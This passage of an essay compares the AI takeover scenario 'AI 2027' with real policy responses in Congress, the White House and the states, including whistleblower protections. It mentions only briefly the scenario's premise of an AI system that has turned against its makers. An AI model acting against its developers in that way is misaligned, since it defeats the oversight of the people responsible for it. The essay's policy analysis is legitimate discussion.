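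The comparison with October is weaker, because Coxon had a warning but no memo showing that a particular system had turned against its makers. The real episode does support the depicted speed of the political reaction. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Congress dismisses the argument that America must win an arms race, and Cruz's change of tone within two days suggests that even people who had made that argument can come to dismiss it. Companies took much longer to offer anything, and what they offered was a promise.

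Kokotajlo and colleagues also seem right that governments act on security fears sooner than on public anger. In their story, officials are nervous before the backlash begins, and in August 2027 the White House tightens export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees without any public demand for it. Security fears also led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, about a year earlier than the measures in the story.

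*AI 2027* misjudged the states, mentioning their laws only as something the White House can override as a favour to OpenBrain. The real White House has been trying to override state laws since 2025, but Congress has not agreed. The state laws that have passed are weak, but they protect employees who speak up and require companies to report serious incidents. A safety researcher in California who found evidence like the story's memo would have some legal protection in reporting it to the authorities, and might not need to go to the *New York Times*.

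In AI 2027, the legislators most eager to stop AI in October 2027 belong mostly to the opposition party. In reality, after the midterms, that party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and will have the power to issue subpoenas. It could begin questioning AI companies nine months before the leak in the scenario, even without a whistleblower.
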